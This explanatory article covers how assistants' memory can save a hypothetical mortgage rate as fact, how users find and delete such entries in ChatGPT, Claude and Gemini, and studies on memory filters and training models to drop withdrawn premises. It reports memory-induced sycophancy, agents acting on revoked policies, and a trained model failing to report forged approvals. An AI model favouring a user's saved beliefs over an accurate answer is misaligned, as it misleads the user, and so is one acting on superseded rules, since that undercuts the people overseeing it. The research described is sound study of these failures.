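To preserve a frame, a record needs to include who spoke, their exact words, whether they asserted or supposed the content, and how far the supposition extends. The record resembles a ledger entry, but it has to make sense in a new chat, where the model can't look back at the original conversation.

| Field | Real loan | What-if |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The rate is 6% | At 3%, the payment would be $1,264.81 |
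| Speaker | User | User supposed the rate; assistant calculated the payment |
| Wording | "Fixed at 6%" | "What would it be at 3%?" |
| Status | Asserted | Supposed |
| Scope | Until the user reports a change | This calculation only |

A saved note should give a claim's status its own field. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims twice, with its status (a rumor, for example) either in a labelled field or in brackets after the claim. A model then compressed each note along with several unrelated ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the status 30.3% of the time with the labelled field and 14.4% with the brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it 56.1% and 40.8% of the time, respectively. Making the text in brackets longer didn't help.

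Compressing eight notes into 25 words or even 12 is extreme, so an ordinary memory system should lose less. Kwon's certainty field also offers only "asserted", "hedged", "rumor" and "unverified". None of these fits the 3%, because the user isn't unsure about the rate, so a developer would have to add "supposed".

Most what-ifs aren't worth saving, but discarding all of them would frustrate a novelist who wants an assistant to remember a character's job for months, or someone comparing refinancing offers who wants to return to the 3% case next week. A reasonable default is to skip one-off questions and save continuing projects with all four kinds of information.

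No published test appears to measure both sides of this choice. A tester could set up the 3% case in one chat and then open two new ones. Asking for a real budget in the first new chat would measure whether the supposition carries over through memory, and asking for the total interest in the 3% case in the second would measure whether the assistant can still use it.

### How models use what is saved

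If a bad entry is saved, the answering model might still ignore it, but the evidence isn't encouraging. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 500 test cases, each with a question and a list of 4 to 16 invented memories. Of these, 200 tested for cross-domain leakage, where a memory about one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. Another 200 tested for memory-induced sycophancy, where a model favors the user's saved beliefs or identity over an objective answer. The remaining 100 required the model to use a relevant memory.

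The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and they counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad, so these figures don't describe everyday use. The table gives failure rates for five of the models.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
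| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 91.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

The last column covers the use of helpful memories, so that a model isn't rewarded for ignoring memory. GPT-4o leaked less than Claude Opus 4.5, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in about half the cases, while Claude almost always used them.

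Filtering memories by their similarity to the question had the same problem. With the strictest filter, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the memories instead, leakage fell to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed, but failure to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

Results from later in 2026 show only modest progress. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, ran the same benchmark on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They grouped memories under headings such as health and finance, and let a model add headings as needed. This lowered leakage by 8.8 points on average without making models worse at using helpful memories, but sycophancy stayed near 95%.

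In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested only memories that were accurate and relevant. Adding them still lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3% across items from three benchmarks, and from 100% to 84% on the PersistBench items alone. Whenever a right answer became wrong, the new answer followed the memory. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 75 questions, so they are rough.

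One remedy is to have a model imagine different tasks in which each memory might come up and work out what the memory can and can't justify in each. For instance, knowing that a user is a cardiologist can justify a more technical explanation but not a different choice of treatment. The model then applies those limits to the actual question.

None of these methods handles a supposition saved as a fact well. A similarity filter would probably keep "The user has a mortgage at 3%" when the user asks for a mortgage budget, and filing it under a finance heading would put it where the model looks. Ning and colleagues' method assumes a memory is true and limits only how the model uses it, and a budget is a proper use of a mortgage rate. Once the supposition is saved, the software can catch the mistake only if the entry includes the user's original question.

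## Reviewing and deleting what an assistant has saved

If an assistant has already saved "The user has a mortgage at 3%", the user has to find and remove the entry. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer settings for this. Removing the entry may not get rid of the 3%, because the figure can also remain in the chat where the user asked the what-if question and in any later chat where the assistant relied on it.

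Most people will probably check their saved entries only after a strange answer, such as a budget of $1,264.81 based on a 3% rate that the chat never mentioned. Reading them now and then would catch mistakes sooner, and needn't take long. In the ChatGPT data that Dash and colleagues studied, people with any saved memories had an average of about 32. But a saved supposition looks like a true entry, so the user has to check each rate, date, job or plan against what they know.

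### Removing a false memory from ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the controls as of late October 2026, though they vary by plan and region. A user could combine them like this:

1. Open "Sources" under the wrong answer, if it appears. It can list a saved memory, past chat, file or email that contributed to the answer.
2. Go to Settings > Personalization > Memory and read the memory summary or the saved memories, depending on which the account shows.
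3. Correct or delete the entry about the 3% mortgage.
4. Delete the chat where the 3% first came up, and any later or archived chats that repeat it. Searching for "1,264.81" may find chats that never mention the rate.
5. Look for the figure in Library files and connected apps. A spreadsheet of the what-if calculation would count.
6. Ask a test question in a new chat.

The first two steps can miss things. Sources may not show everything that shaped a response, so an empty list doesn't rule out memory as a cause. OpenAI describes the memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A user who finds no mention of a mortgage there can't conclude that the 3% figure is gone from ChatGPT's memory.

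The controls also differ in what they leave behind.

| Control | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an entry | Changes what ChatGPT remembers | The original chat |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the information | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
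| Deleting the chat | Removes the conversation | Any separate saved memory |
| Turning off "Reference chat history" | Schedules information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes what the summary shows and turns memory off | All past chats |

The "Don't mention this again" control doesn't suit false premises well. An assistant can still use a false 3% rate to recommend $1,264.81 without mentioning the rate, and OpenAI promises only fewer references. The control seems better suited to true information that the user is tired of hearing about.

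"Delete and turn off memory" is much more drastic, but its effect may not last. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history, possibly including the one about the 3% loan.

### Deleting the entry but keeping the chat

If the user deletes only the saved entry "3% mortgage", the original chat still contains "fixed at 6%", the question "What would it be at 3%?" and the reply of $1,264.81. If ChatGPT can draw on past chats, it may use this one the next time the user asks about a mortgage budget.

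This is still an improvement, because the chat includes the word "would" and the real rate, which the saved entry lacked. A model that received the whole exchange could work out that the 3% was hypothetical. But OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how much of a past chat reaches the model, and a passage from the assistant's reply could be as misleading as the entry was. ChatGPT also keeps updating its memory from past chats, so it might save the same mistake again.

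Deleting the chat removes that source but can also remove true information. The user may have mentioned the 6% only in that chat, or the memory system may have replaced an older 6% entry with the false one. Before deleting the chat, the user should open a new one and write something like "Remember that my mortgage is $300,000 over 30 years at a fixed 6%." The message is better without "not 3%", which would put the false rate back into the history.

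Deleting the chat also makes it harder to return to the hypothetical. After a long comparison of refinancing offers, the user would do better to correct the saved entry and keep the chat, accepting some risk that the 3% figure will resurface.

### Checking that the premise has gone

The test question should be one whose answer the premise would change, such as "What should I budget each month next year for the mortgage?" Asking "What is my mortgage rate?" is a weaker test, because the assistant could answer it correctly and still get the budget wrong. The question also shouldn't mention 3%, since that would put the premise into the new chat.

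| Reply in the new chat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $1,264.81, or advice on investing the spare $533.84 | Some source still contains the premise |
| $1,798.65 | ChatGPT remembered the real loan and used it |
| A question about the loan or its rate | The answer used neither rate |
| An estimate for a typical mortgage | The answer used neither rate, and ChatGPT guessed instead of asking |

OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to take effect, so a wrong answer within minutes doesn't prove that the deletion failed. One correct answer is also weak evidence that it worked, because ChatGPT looks for remembered information only when it seems likely to improve a response. If a leftover source affected three answers in ten, five correct answers in a row would still happen about 17% of the time, and ten in a row about 3%.

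A test chat can become a source too, so if it produces another budget of $1,264.81, the user should delete that chat as well. A temporary chat that uses existing memories avoids this problem because it can't create new ones. But OpenAI's description of that option mentions memories, custom instructions and plugins, but not past chats, so an ordinary chat may be the more thorough test.

*How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) reports an informal test of this kind. Ellis had told Gemini about two cats, and then typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats" into its memory settings. Gemini could no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, but it remembered that Ellis had made a change to its memory about cats. A similar trace of the mortgage would be harmless if it recorded only that the user had edited a rate, but it could cause trouble if it included the 3%.

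That was one reporter, one fact and a direct question about it, so it doesn't show how often a deleted premise still affects later advice. The help pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain what the controls are supposed to do but don't give figures for this either, so a user has to test whether the answers improve.

### Claude and Gemini

The three assistants have similar controls, but some differences matter when a false premise has been saved. The dates in the table are those of the companies' help pages. The details of Gemini's memory summary come from news reports.

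| | ChatGPT (October 2026) | Claude (November 2026) | Gemini (March to November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Settings > Personalization > Memory | Settings > Your Claude > Manage | Settings > Personal Intelligence > Memory summary |
| What the user sees | A high-level summary or a list of saved memories | Everything Claude remembers, by topic | A summary by category, with a history of changes |
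| Removing one detail | Delete or correct it | Edit or delete the topic | Edit the summary or type a request |
| What deleting a chat leaves | Separate saved memories | Memory entries from that chat | Copies in connected apps |
| A chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary | Incognito, or memory turned off | Temporary |

Anthropic says its list of topics shows exactly what Claude remembers, so a 3% entry should be easier to find there than in a summary. A user can also tell Claude in a chat to change or forget something, and the update applies from the next conversation. Users can delete individual entries only while memory is on. "Pause memory" doesn't help much with a false entry, because Claude keeps it and uses it again when the user ends the pause. "Reset memory" permanently deletes everything, including project memories.

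Even after a user deletes the memory entry, Claude's chat search could retrieve the 3% example from the original chat. This can happen on paid plans when the user asks Claude to find an earlier discussion of the mortgage. Answers that use the search link to the chats they drew on and offer a way to delete those chats. Users can also turn the search off.

In Claude's current memory system, deleting a chat leaves the memory entries saved from it in place. In the older system, which a few organizations still use, Anthropic says that deleting a conversation also removes it from the memory summary within 24 hours. Someone used to the older system could delete the chat about the 3% loan and wrongly assume that the saved rate was gone too.

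Gemini's memory summary appeared in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google officially limits it to adults in the United States with a paid AI plan, but that it also worked in a web browser on a free account elsewhere. Ellis had the same experience. Users can still ask Gemini what it remembers, as they could before the summary existed, but Ellis found the answers inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. A mortgage may therefore still be saved even if the reply doesn't mention it.

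Connected apps make deletion harder. In March 2026, Google told users that removing information Gemini had learned from an app required both disconnecting the app and deleting every chat that contained the information. If users do only one, Gemini may find the information again in an old chat or in the app. For example, it could still find a 3% offer in a lender's email after the user deletes the chats that mention it. Deleting the email may not affect Gemini until days later.

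Google also deletes old Gemini activity automatically. As of July 2026, it did so after 18 months by default. Users could shorten this to three months, but that is still a long time to leave a wrong mortgage rate in place.

In March, Gemini had an especially useful diagnostic option, "Try without personalization", which regenerated a reply without using personalization. If Gemini ordinarily answers $1,264.81 but asks about the loan when this option is used, then a past chat, saved instruction or connected app probably supplied the 3%. This test is more informative than the "Your saved info" label under some replies, which Gemini may display by mistake, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

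### Temporary chats and separate projects

A user who knows that a question is hypothetical can avoid the cleanup by asking it in a chat that adds nothing to memory. The assistant can still use the 3% figure throughout that chat.

ChatGPT's temporary chats suit the mortgage question well. Before starting one, the user chooses whether it may use existing memories. With memories on, ChatGPT can compare the two payments using the real loan of $300,000 at 6%, without saving anything about the 3% rate. The "Unpersonalized" setting also keeps existing memories out, but the user has to state the loan terms again. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and ChatGPT may use it for personalization.

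Claude offers two ways to keep a what-if out of memory. An incognito chat isn't available to memory or to later searches of past chats. A chat with memory turned off doesn't use or add to memory, but it stays in the history, where Claude can find it when searching from another chat. An incognito chat is safer for a what-if that the user won't need again. Anthropic also designed Claude not to save or later search any chat in which it has used accounts linked through its Personal Finance feature, so a what-if there should stay out of memory without the user doing anything.

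Turning off personalization for one Gemini chat keeps past chats and connected apps from influencing that chat, but Google warns that Gemini can still save it and use it to personalize another one. The setting would protect a sincere budget question from an old 3% premise, but if the user asked the 3% question with personalization off, the premise could still affect later chats. To prevent that, the user needs a temporary chat.

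Like branching, all these options require the user to think ahead. This is hardest with a what-if question in the middle of an ordinary chat, because ChatGPT and Claude don't let users change the memory setting for a chat once it has started. The user would have to ask the question in a separate chat.

Temporary chats are also inconvenient for a long-running hypothetical, such as a novel or a comparison of refinancing offers. A project, which groups related chats, can keep its premises together and out of other chats, but only with the right memory setting.

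OpenAI describes project-only memory in its instructions for regulated workplace accounts. Chats in the project can refer to one another, but not to chats outside it, and outside chats can't refer to them. A user could keep all the refinancing what-ifs in one project and ask for the real household budget elsewhere. A supposition in one of the project's chats can still affect a sincere answer in another, so asking for the real budget there would defeat the purpose.

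Claude's projects no longer provide this separation by default. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic described each project's memory as separate from other projects and ordinary chats. By late November, Claude could use a project's memory in chats outside the project if the user had memory turned on. To keep the 3% case inside its project, the user must now turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page. Anyone who set up a project for fiction or what-ifs under the older arrangement should check that setting.

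### Marking a record invalid or withholding it

The help pages don't describe what happens internally when a user corrects a memory. The software might delete the old version, or it might keep it and mark it as out of date. A marked version could still affect the next answer unless the software checks for the mark and ignores that version.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this in five memory systems for building AI agents: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the subject. An agent read the records the system returned and chose between a safe action and an unsafe one. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. The study had nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

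Shen and colleagues separate the unsafe-action rate into two parts:

P(unsafe action) = P(system returns the old policy) × P(unsafe action | it returns the old policy)

Marking a record invalid does not by itself change either part, because in the usual design the model receives a record's text without its status. If a mortgage record is marked "invalid since May", the model would still receive "The rate is 3%", next to another record that reads "The rate is 6%". Withholding the invalid record makes the first part zero, so the second part no longer matters.

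Only two setups returned a record with a verified invalid mark that could be used for filtering. Graphiti did so by default, and Mem0 did so only after the researchers turned off its normal filter. Both ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario, perhaps because the old policies tended to be worded more absolutely. The table combines these two systems.

| Defense | Unsafe actions |
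|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter at the memory store | 0 of 1,620 |

The prompt helped little because nothing in the model's input identified the superseded policy. It made one model, Gemma 3 27B, slightly worse, raising its rate from 38.9% to 43.3%. The output filter did better, but the researchers gave it the text of the old policies, which was an unrealistic advantage. The filter at the store had the simpler task of stopping marked records from reaching the model.

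The researchers tested the effect of this step by running Mem0 on identical data with its normal filter on and off. Turning the filter off changed the outcome from safe to unsafe in 39 of 81 combinations of scenario and model, and never from unsafe to safe. Using a more capable model did not make up for the missing filter. Without a defense, GPT-5.5 took the unsafe action in 33.3% of trials, compared with 15.0% for the much lighter Grok-4-Fast.

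The clean result at the store also depends on a correct mark, which the researchers supplied in those runs. In other runs, the systems had to recognize from ordinary text that one policy had replaced another. Zep recorded the change in six of nine scenarios and Graphiti in four. Mem0, LangMem and cognee stored both policies but never recorded the change. An assistant told "my rate is actually 6%" has to recognize the same kind of change, so it is worth checking the saved entries after making a correction in a chat.

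Shen and colleagues built a guard for such cases that sits between the agent and the memory system. It withholds records marked invalid and checks for pairs of records with incompatible values. If it can determine which record is older, it withholds that record. Otherwise it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version used the order of the search results to break ties, and on one system it withheld the current policy every time, raising the unsafe-action rate from 0% to 100%.

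When the systems received plain text, the finished guard prevented every unsafe action on Mem0 but only lowered the count on Zep from 364 to 315 of 810. Across all the setups, it also wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records, a form of over-correction that deprives the model of true information it may need for the next answer.

These results come from replaced policies in developer tools, so the 43.1% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would mishandle a memory that a user has corrected. Also, unlike a replaced policy, the 3% rate was never valid. The user stated the real 6% first and asked about 3% afterwards. If the system saved both as facts, the 3% record would be newer, and the guard would withhold the true rate.

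## Training models to let go of withdrawn premises

Training changes how the model uses the information it receives, whereas a filter at the memory store keeps a bad record from reaching the model. After training, a hypothetical question such as "What would it be at 3%?" could stay in the conversation without affecting a later budget. Only a developer who can update the model's parameters can train it this way, and the change affects every user, including those who want to work inside a hypothetical.

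A model can earn full reward by ignoring every premise if the user drops the premise in every training conversation, or by keeping every premise if the user never drops one. Varshney and Yadav saw something like the second problem with StateWise, when training on current rules made one model follow withdrawn rules more often.

### A matched set of conversations

A better training set ends every conversation with the same question and varies only what has happened to the premise. In the invented set below, every conversation begins with a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage at a fixed 6% and ends with "What should I budget each month for the mortgage?"

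| Premise | What the user says in between | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised | Asks why the length of the loan matters | $1,798.65 |
| Kept | "Suppose the rate is 3% until I say stop." | $1,264.81 |
| Withdrawn | Supposes 3%, then says "Stop there, that's the end of the example." | $1,798.65 |
| Replaced in the what-if | Supposes 3%, then says "Make it 3.5%." | $1,347.13 |
| Replaced in reality | Supposes 3%, then says "I've just refinanced the $300,000 at 3% for 30 years." | $1,264.81 |
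| Reopened | Ends the 3% example, then says "Go back to the 3% example." | $1,264.81 |

Because the last question never changes, the model can't learn to look for a giveaway such as "actual" or "in that case".

If each row counts equally, a model that always used the last rate mentioned would still be right in five of the six conversations, while one that always used 6% would be right in two. The developer could fix this imbalance by writing four versions of the withdrawn conversation. The user might end the example outright, reject the idea of refinancing, change the subject, or return to the mortgage after a long talk about other things. Each rule would then be right in five of nine conversations, provided the endings don't repeat the 6%.

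The numbers should vary too. If the real rate were always the higher one, a model could learn to pick the higher rate. Some sets should have a real rate of 3% and a supposed rate of 6%.

### How Intent-OPSD works

Chen and colleagues introduced the training method Intent-OPSD alongside the Intent-Eval benchmark. It trains models on the benchmark's four kinds of conversation (no interruption, neutral questions, a rejected change or an accepted one), which come closest to this design. A model that always kept the original requirement would be right in three of the four, as would one that always adopted any proposed change.

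OPSD stands for on-policy self-distillation. Self-distillation trains a model to match the answers that a copy of itself gives when shown a better input. "On-policy" means that the model trains on text it has just written itself. The copy is the teacher and the model in training is the student. For the chef who buys 4 bags of onions and considers buying 2, training works like this:

1. The researchers write the whole task as a single message in two versions, one with 4 bags and one with 2. They keep the task only if the teacher solves both.
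2. A simulated user reveals the task to the student piece by piece, adding the questions or the proposal along the way. The student replies at each turn.
3. The student writes its final answer with the full dialogue in view, including any rejected proposal.
4. The frozen teacher receives only the single message that matches the user's decision. If the user rejected the change, the message says 4 bags. If the user accepted it, the message says 2.
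5. At each token of the student's answer, the software compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. It then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

During training, the student writes the answer and the teacher only supplies probabilities for continuing it, so the student gets feedback throughout the text, whether it is right or wrong. After training, the student works from the dialogue alone.

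The comparison in the last step uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let P be the student's distribution over next tokens, Q the teacher's, and M their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/M(x)]

where each sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, when they have no token in common.

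Suppose a student has written "Your rate is" and gives "3" a 70% probability of coming next and "6" a 30% probability. The teacher, whose message mentions only the 6% loan, gives them 10% and 90%. The average of the two distributions is 40% and 60%, and the divergence is 0.205. If training moves the student to 20% and 80%, the divergence falls to 0.010.

The loss for one conversation is the average divergence over the T tokens of the student's answer:

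L = (1/T) Σ JS(Pₜ, Qₜ)

The total loss gives the four conversations equal weight.

### What Intent-OPSD improved

Chen and colleagues trained four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) separately on mathematics, programming, database queries and calls to software tools. They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learned to reproduce the teacher's correct answers to the same dialogues. The table gives mean accuracy over the 16 combinations of model and task.

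| Conversation | Before training | Fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 46.10% | 55.57% | 59.42% |
| Neutral questions | 42.71% | 51.83% | 55.55% |
| Accepted change | 40.96% | 43.03% | 50.93% |
| Rejected change | 31.46% | 39.13% | 38.57% |
| Mean | 40.31% | 47.39% | 51.12% |

The overall gain of 10.81 points is substantial, but it is smallest after a rejected change, the condition most like a closed supposition. In that condition, Intent-OPSD did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

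Before training, the models were 11.3 points less accurate after a rejected change than after neutral questions. This gap grew to 12.7 points with fine-tuning and 17.0 with Intent-OPSD. As a share of accuracy after neutral questions, accuracy after a rejection fell from 74% to 69% with Intent-OPSD. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from handling tasks that arrive in pieces, with little sign that the models got better at letting go of a rejected idea.

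The rise in Gemma's accuracy on software tools, from 28.85% to 75.96%, also accounts for about two-fifths of the average gain after rejections. In four of the 16 combinations, accuracy after a rejection fell. The largest drop was for Qwen3-8B in mathematics, from 37.86% to 23.30% (39 problems to 24 out of 103). Fine-tuning also lowered its accuracy, but only to 28.16%.

Over the same training, Qwen3-8B improved from 54.37% to 64.08% in mathematics when the user accepted the change. It may have become more likely to adopt whatever the user last proposed, though this is a guess based on one model and one training run. A developer who looked only at results for accepted changes would have missed the damage.

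Repeated rejections lowered the trained models' accuracy too. After four rounds of proposing and rejecting, accuracy was 26.81% without training, 38.58% with fine-tuning and 35.22% with Intent-OPSD. Fine-tuning was ahead at every depth from one to four rounds, even though Intent-OPSD started from a higher score.

The way the teacher gives feedback might explain part of this. Once a student has written "at 3%", the teacher predicts what follows those words, and its predictions may assume the same rate. Feedback against the wrong rate would then come mainly at the few tokens where the student first produced it. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

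The method also needs a correct statement of which premises still apply in each training conversation. Intent-Eval's conversations come with these statements because of how they were built, but real conversations don't. A model could write them, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues' mediator does during live use, but if it wrongly stated that the 3% was the user's real rate, the student model would learn the same error.

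### Teachers with single-turn or cleaned inputs

Two earlier methods train a model on its own better answers, but their training data includes no withdrawn requirements. Both address the loss of accuracy that Laban and colleagues found when a user gives a task in pieces.

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) begins with supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model to wait or ask for missing details. In the second stage, the teacher receives all the user's details as a bulleted list in one message and writes an answer. The student receives the conversation, including its own earlier replies, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of that answer. The loss is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

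On mathematics problems revealed in pieces, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% the untrained model scored on the bulleted lists. The other four models reached 92% to 100% of their own single-message scores. The first stage alone brought Llama to only 55.6%, and adding the second stage with stock replies in the conversation brought it to 60.0%, so practice with its own replies made a large difference.

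The training did not make models too reluctant to answer. Even after the user had revealed everything, Llama gave no answer in 22.2% of conversations before training and 3.3% afterwards. But the score of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 60.2% to 52.6% on the bulleted lists.

The simulated users in training never take anything back. Chen, Wu and Leskovec ran a small separate test in which the user gives false values and later corrects them, for example by saying that a pair of shoes costs $250 and then that it costs $320. The trained Llama solved 69.5% of these problems, compared with 71.0% of the same problems without the false values. The small drop is reassuring, but the test used only 20 problems, each run ten times, and did not include the untrained model, which might have done just as well. Each correction also supplied a new value, so the model never had to drop a premise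 and return to an earlier one.

In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) focus on the harm done by the model's own earlier replies. They first measured it by deleting those replies from finished conversations and having an untrained Qwen2.5-7B answer again, which raised accuracy from 60.2% to 78.0% on mathematics and from 16.8% to 54.5% on software tools.

Their training tries to get the same benefit with the replies still in place. While the conversation is under way, the teacher receives the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's. For the final answer, it also receives a complete statement of the task. The student therefore learns to write better replies along the way as well as a better answer at the end. Because some of its practice replies stray so far that the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide, the method gives each reply a weight:

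w = m / (m + d)

Here d is the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities for the reply, and m is the median gap so far in the conversation. A reply with the median gap gets a weight of 0.5, and one with three times that gap gets 0.25.

MAIGO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on tasks revealed in pieces from 52.8% to 66.1%, but only to 61.6% without training on the intermediate replies. Accuracy on tasks given in one message barely changed (79.3% before, 78.6% after), partly because a fifth of the training steps used such tasks. On software-tool tasks, the trained model scored 46.8%, while the untrained model scored 54.5% when its old replies were deleted, although the scoring differed slightly.

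The three methods would give their teachers different inputs for the mortgage budget.

| Method | What the teacher would receive | Do users in the training data take anything back? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-OPSD | One message with the 6% loan | Yes |
| MAIGO | Every user message, including the 3% question, then a full statement of the task | No |
| *Found in Conversation* | A list of everything the user said, including the 3% question | No |

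MAIGO's approach should help most with the paragraphs in the assistant's replies that do arithmetic with the 3% figure. Neither MAIGO nor *Found in Conversation* has a step for deciding that the user's own 3% no longer applies, so the full statement or the list would have to leave it out. Training a model to remember the user's words better might even make carryover worse. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model trained to preserve requirements could also make harmful objectives more persistent.

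### Planting wrong answers in the conversation

Another kind of training deliberately gives the model bad context and rewards it for answering correctly anyway. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) use the title term for cases where earlier text narrows a model's answers or leads it to repeat a mistake. In tests of spatial reasoning, a wrong suggestion from the user lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 84.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4.1's from 45.6% to 17.9%.

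The training used three small models and multiple-choice questions on science and social reasoning. Some prompts included a wrong answer from the user ("I think the correct answer is..."), and others included wrong answers that the assistant had supposedly given earlier. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for choosing the correct option. The comparison models were trained the same way, but without the planted wrong answers.

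When the user made a wrong suggestion, the three models averaged 33% across six tests, both before training and after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training with planted mistakes raised the average to 52%, a relative gain of 60%. When the mistakes came from the assistant, Nam and colleagues report a relative gain of 43%. The improvement generally carried over to tests the models had not trained on, but Qwen3-4B lost about 4 points on one broad knowledge test when the user suggested a wrong answer.

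The training did not reliably help models to correct themselves. Each model had three attempts at a set of graduate-level science questions and could see its previous attempts. Gemma 2 2B's final score was 34.9% after training with planted mistakes, compared with 26.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B gained only about a point each, and scores on social questions barely changed. Ignoring a planted error keeps a model at its usual level, but it doesn't give the model the knowledge to solve a problem it has just got wrong. A model's own mistakes may also be harder to ignore than randomly chosen ones, because they are answers it was already likely to give.

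The mortgage case needs only the first of these abilities. The assistant can already calculate a payment at 6%, but it has to avoid being influenced by the $1,264.81 it gave earlier. This kind of training might therefore help.

However, the training data are one-sided, unlike the matched mortgage set. Every planted answer was wrong, so a model could earn reward by distrusting whatever the conversation suggested. With four options, ruling out the planted one raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. Nam and colleagues tried correct suggestions on untrained models but report no such test after training. This matters because other models trained against sycophancy accepted a user's correct suggestion less than half the time. A model that had learned to distrust "I think the answer is..." might also resist a premise such as "Suppose the rate is 3%."

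### Withdrawing only what has lost its support

When a supposition ends, the model should drop only the conclusions that depend on it. Suppose a user planned to save $500 a month because of the lower payment at 3%, then mentioned a pay rise that would cover the $500 by itself. When the 3% example ends, the model has to drop the payment of $1,264.81 but can keep the savings plan.

In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to make this distinction in a simulated purchasing office. The model has several actions ready, such as placing an order, and each depends on conditions like a supplier's certificate or a manager's permission. Events then cancel or restore some of those conditions. After every event, the model must decide whether each action should go ahead, stop, resume, shrink to a safer partial version, or wait for a check or permission.

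Abouzahra compared two sets of 3,000 training scenarios. The enriched set added actions that had a second source of support, permissions that depended on other permissions, and more cases in which a partial version was right. The table gives results on scenario types that neither set included. The enriched column covers three models that differed only in the wording of their instructions.

| Test | Untrained Qwen2.5-3B | Original set | Enriched set |
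|---|---|---|---|
| Stops an action that has lost its support | 3% | 47% | 66–86% |
| Wrongly stops an action that still has other support | 0 of 34 | 26 of 34 | 0–1 of 34 |
| Keeps an action whose permission is independent of the cancelled one | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 6–9 of 18 |
| Cuts back the last action in a forbidden combination | 5 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0–3 of 19 |

The untrained model made no mistakes in the second row because it almost never stopped anything. The model trained on the original set learned to stop actions, but it usually stopped them whenever an event affected one of their conditions, even if another condition was enough to support them. The model trained on the enriched set seems to have learned to continue actions that still had enough support. In the mortgage case, an assistant trained on the original set might discard the savings plan along with the 3% figure.

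The models with enriched training could also resume actions they had stopped. On familiar types of scenarios, they correctly restarted 31 to 39 actions after a repair, out of 31 to 40 opportunities. These counts include only actions the model had stopped earlier, so they don't measure recovery across all repairs. Still, of the training studies, this one comes closest to reopening a closed frame.

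Fine-tuning damaged other abilities. When a manager lost authority, the enriched models dropped more of the permissions that depended on that manager, but also more of those that didn't. They almost stopped cutting back forbidden combinations, which their instructions required but their training examples didn't cover. Larger untrained models followed this rule in 13 or 14 of the 19 cases. None of the trained models reported any of the 150 illegitimate events, such as forged approvals, in the familiar scenarios, although about a quarter of the training steps included a report. Abouzahra could not explain that failure.

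This was hard to see from the overall score. The best enriched model matched the correct policy on 92% of decisions in unfamiliar types of scenario but handled none of the 19 forbidden combinations correctly.

The comparisons are imperfect because each version of the training ran only once, the enriched set changed several things together, and the untrained models ran at lower numerical precision than the trained ones. Even so, the difference between 26 mistakes and at most 1 is hard to attribute to chance. Abouzahra recommends training on pairs of similar cases that call for opposite treatment, which is also the principle behind the mortgage set.

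### What the studies tested besides withdrawal

All five studies tested tasks with one correct outcome, and none measured whether models used a frame in a legitimate hypothetical. Some included checks that would catch related kinds of over-correction.

| Study | Closest check on over-correction | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
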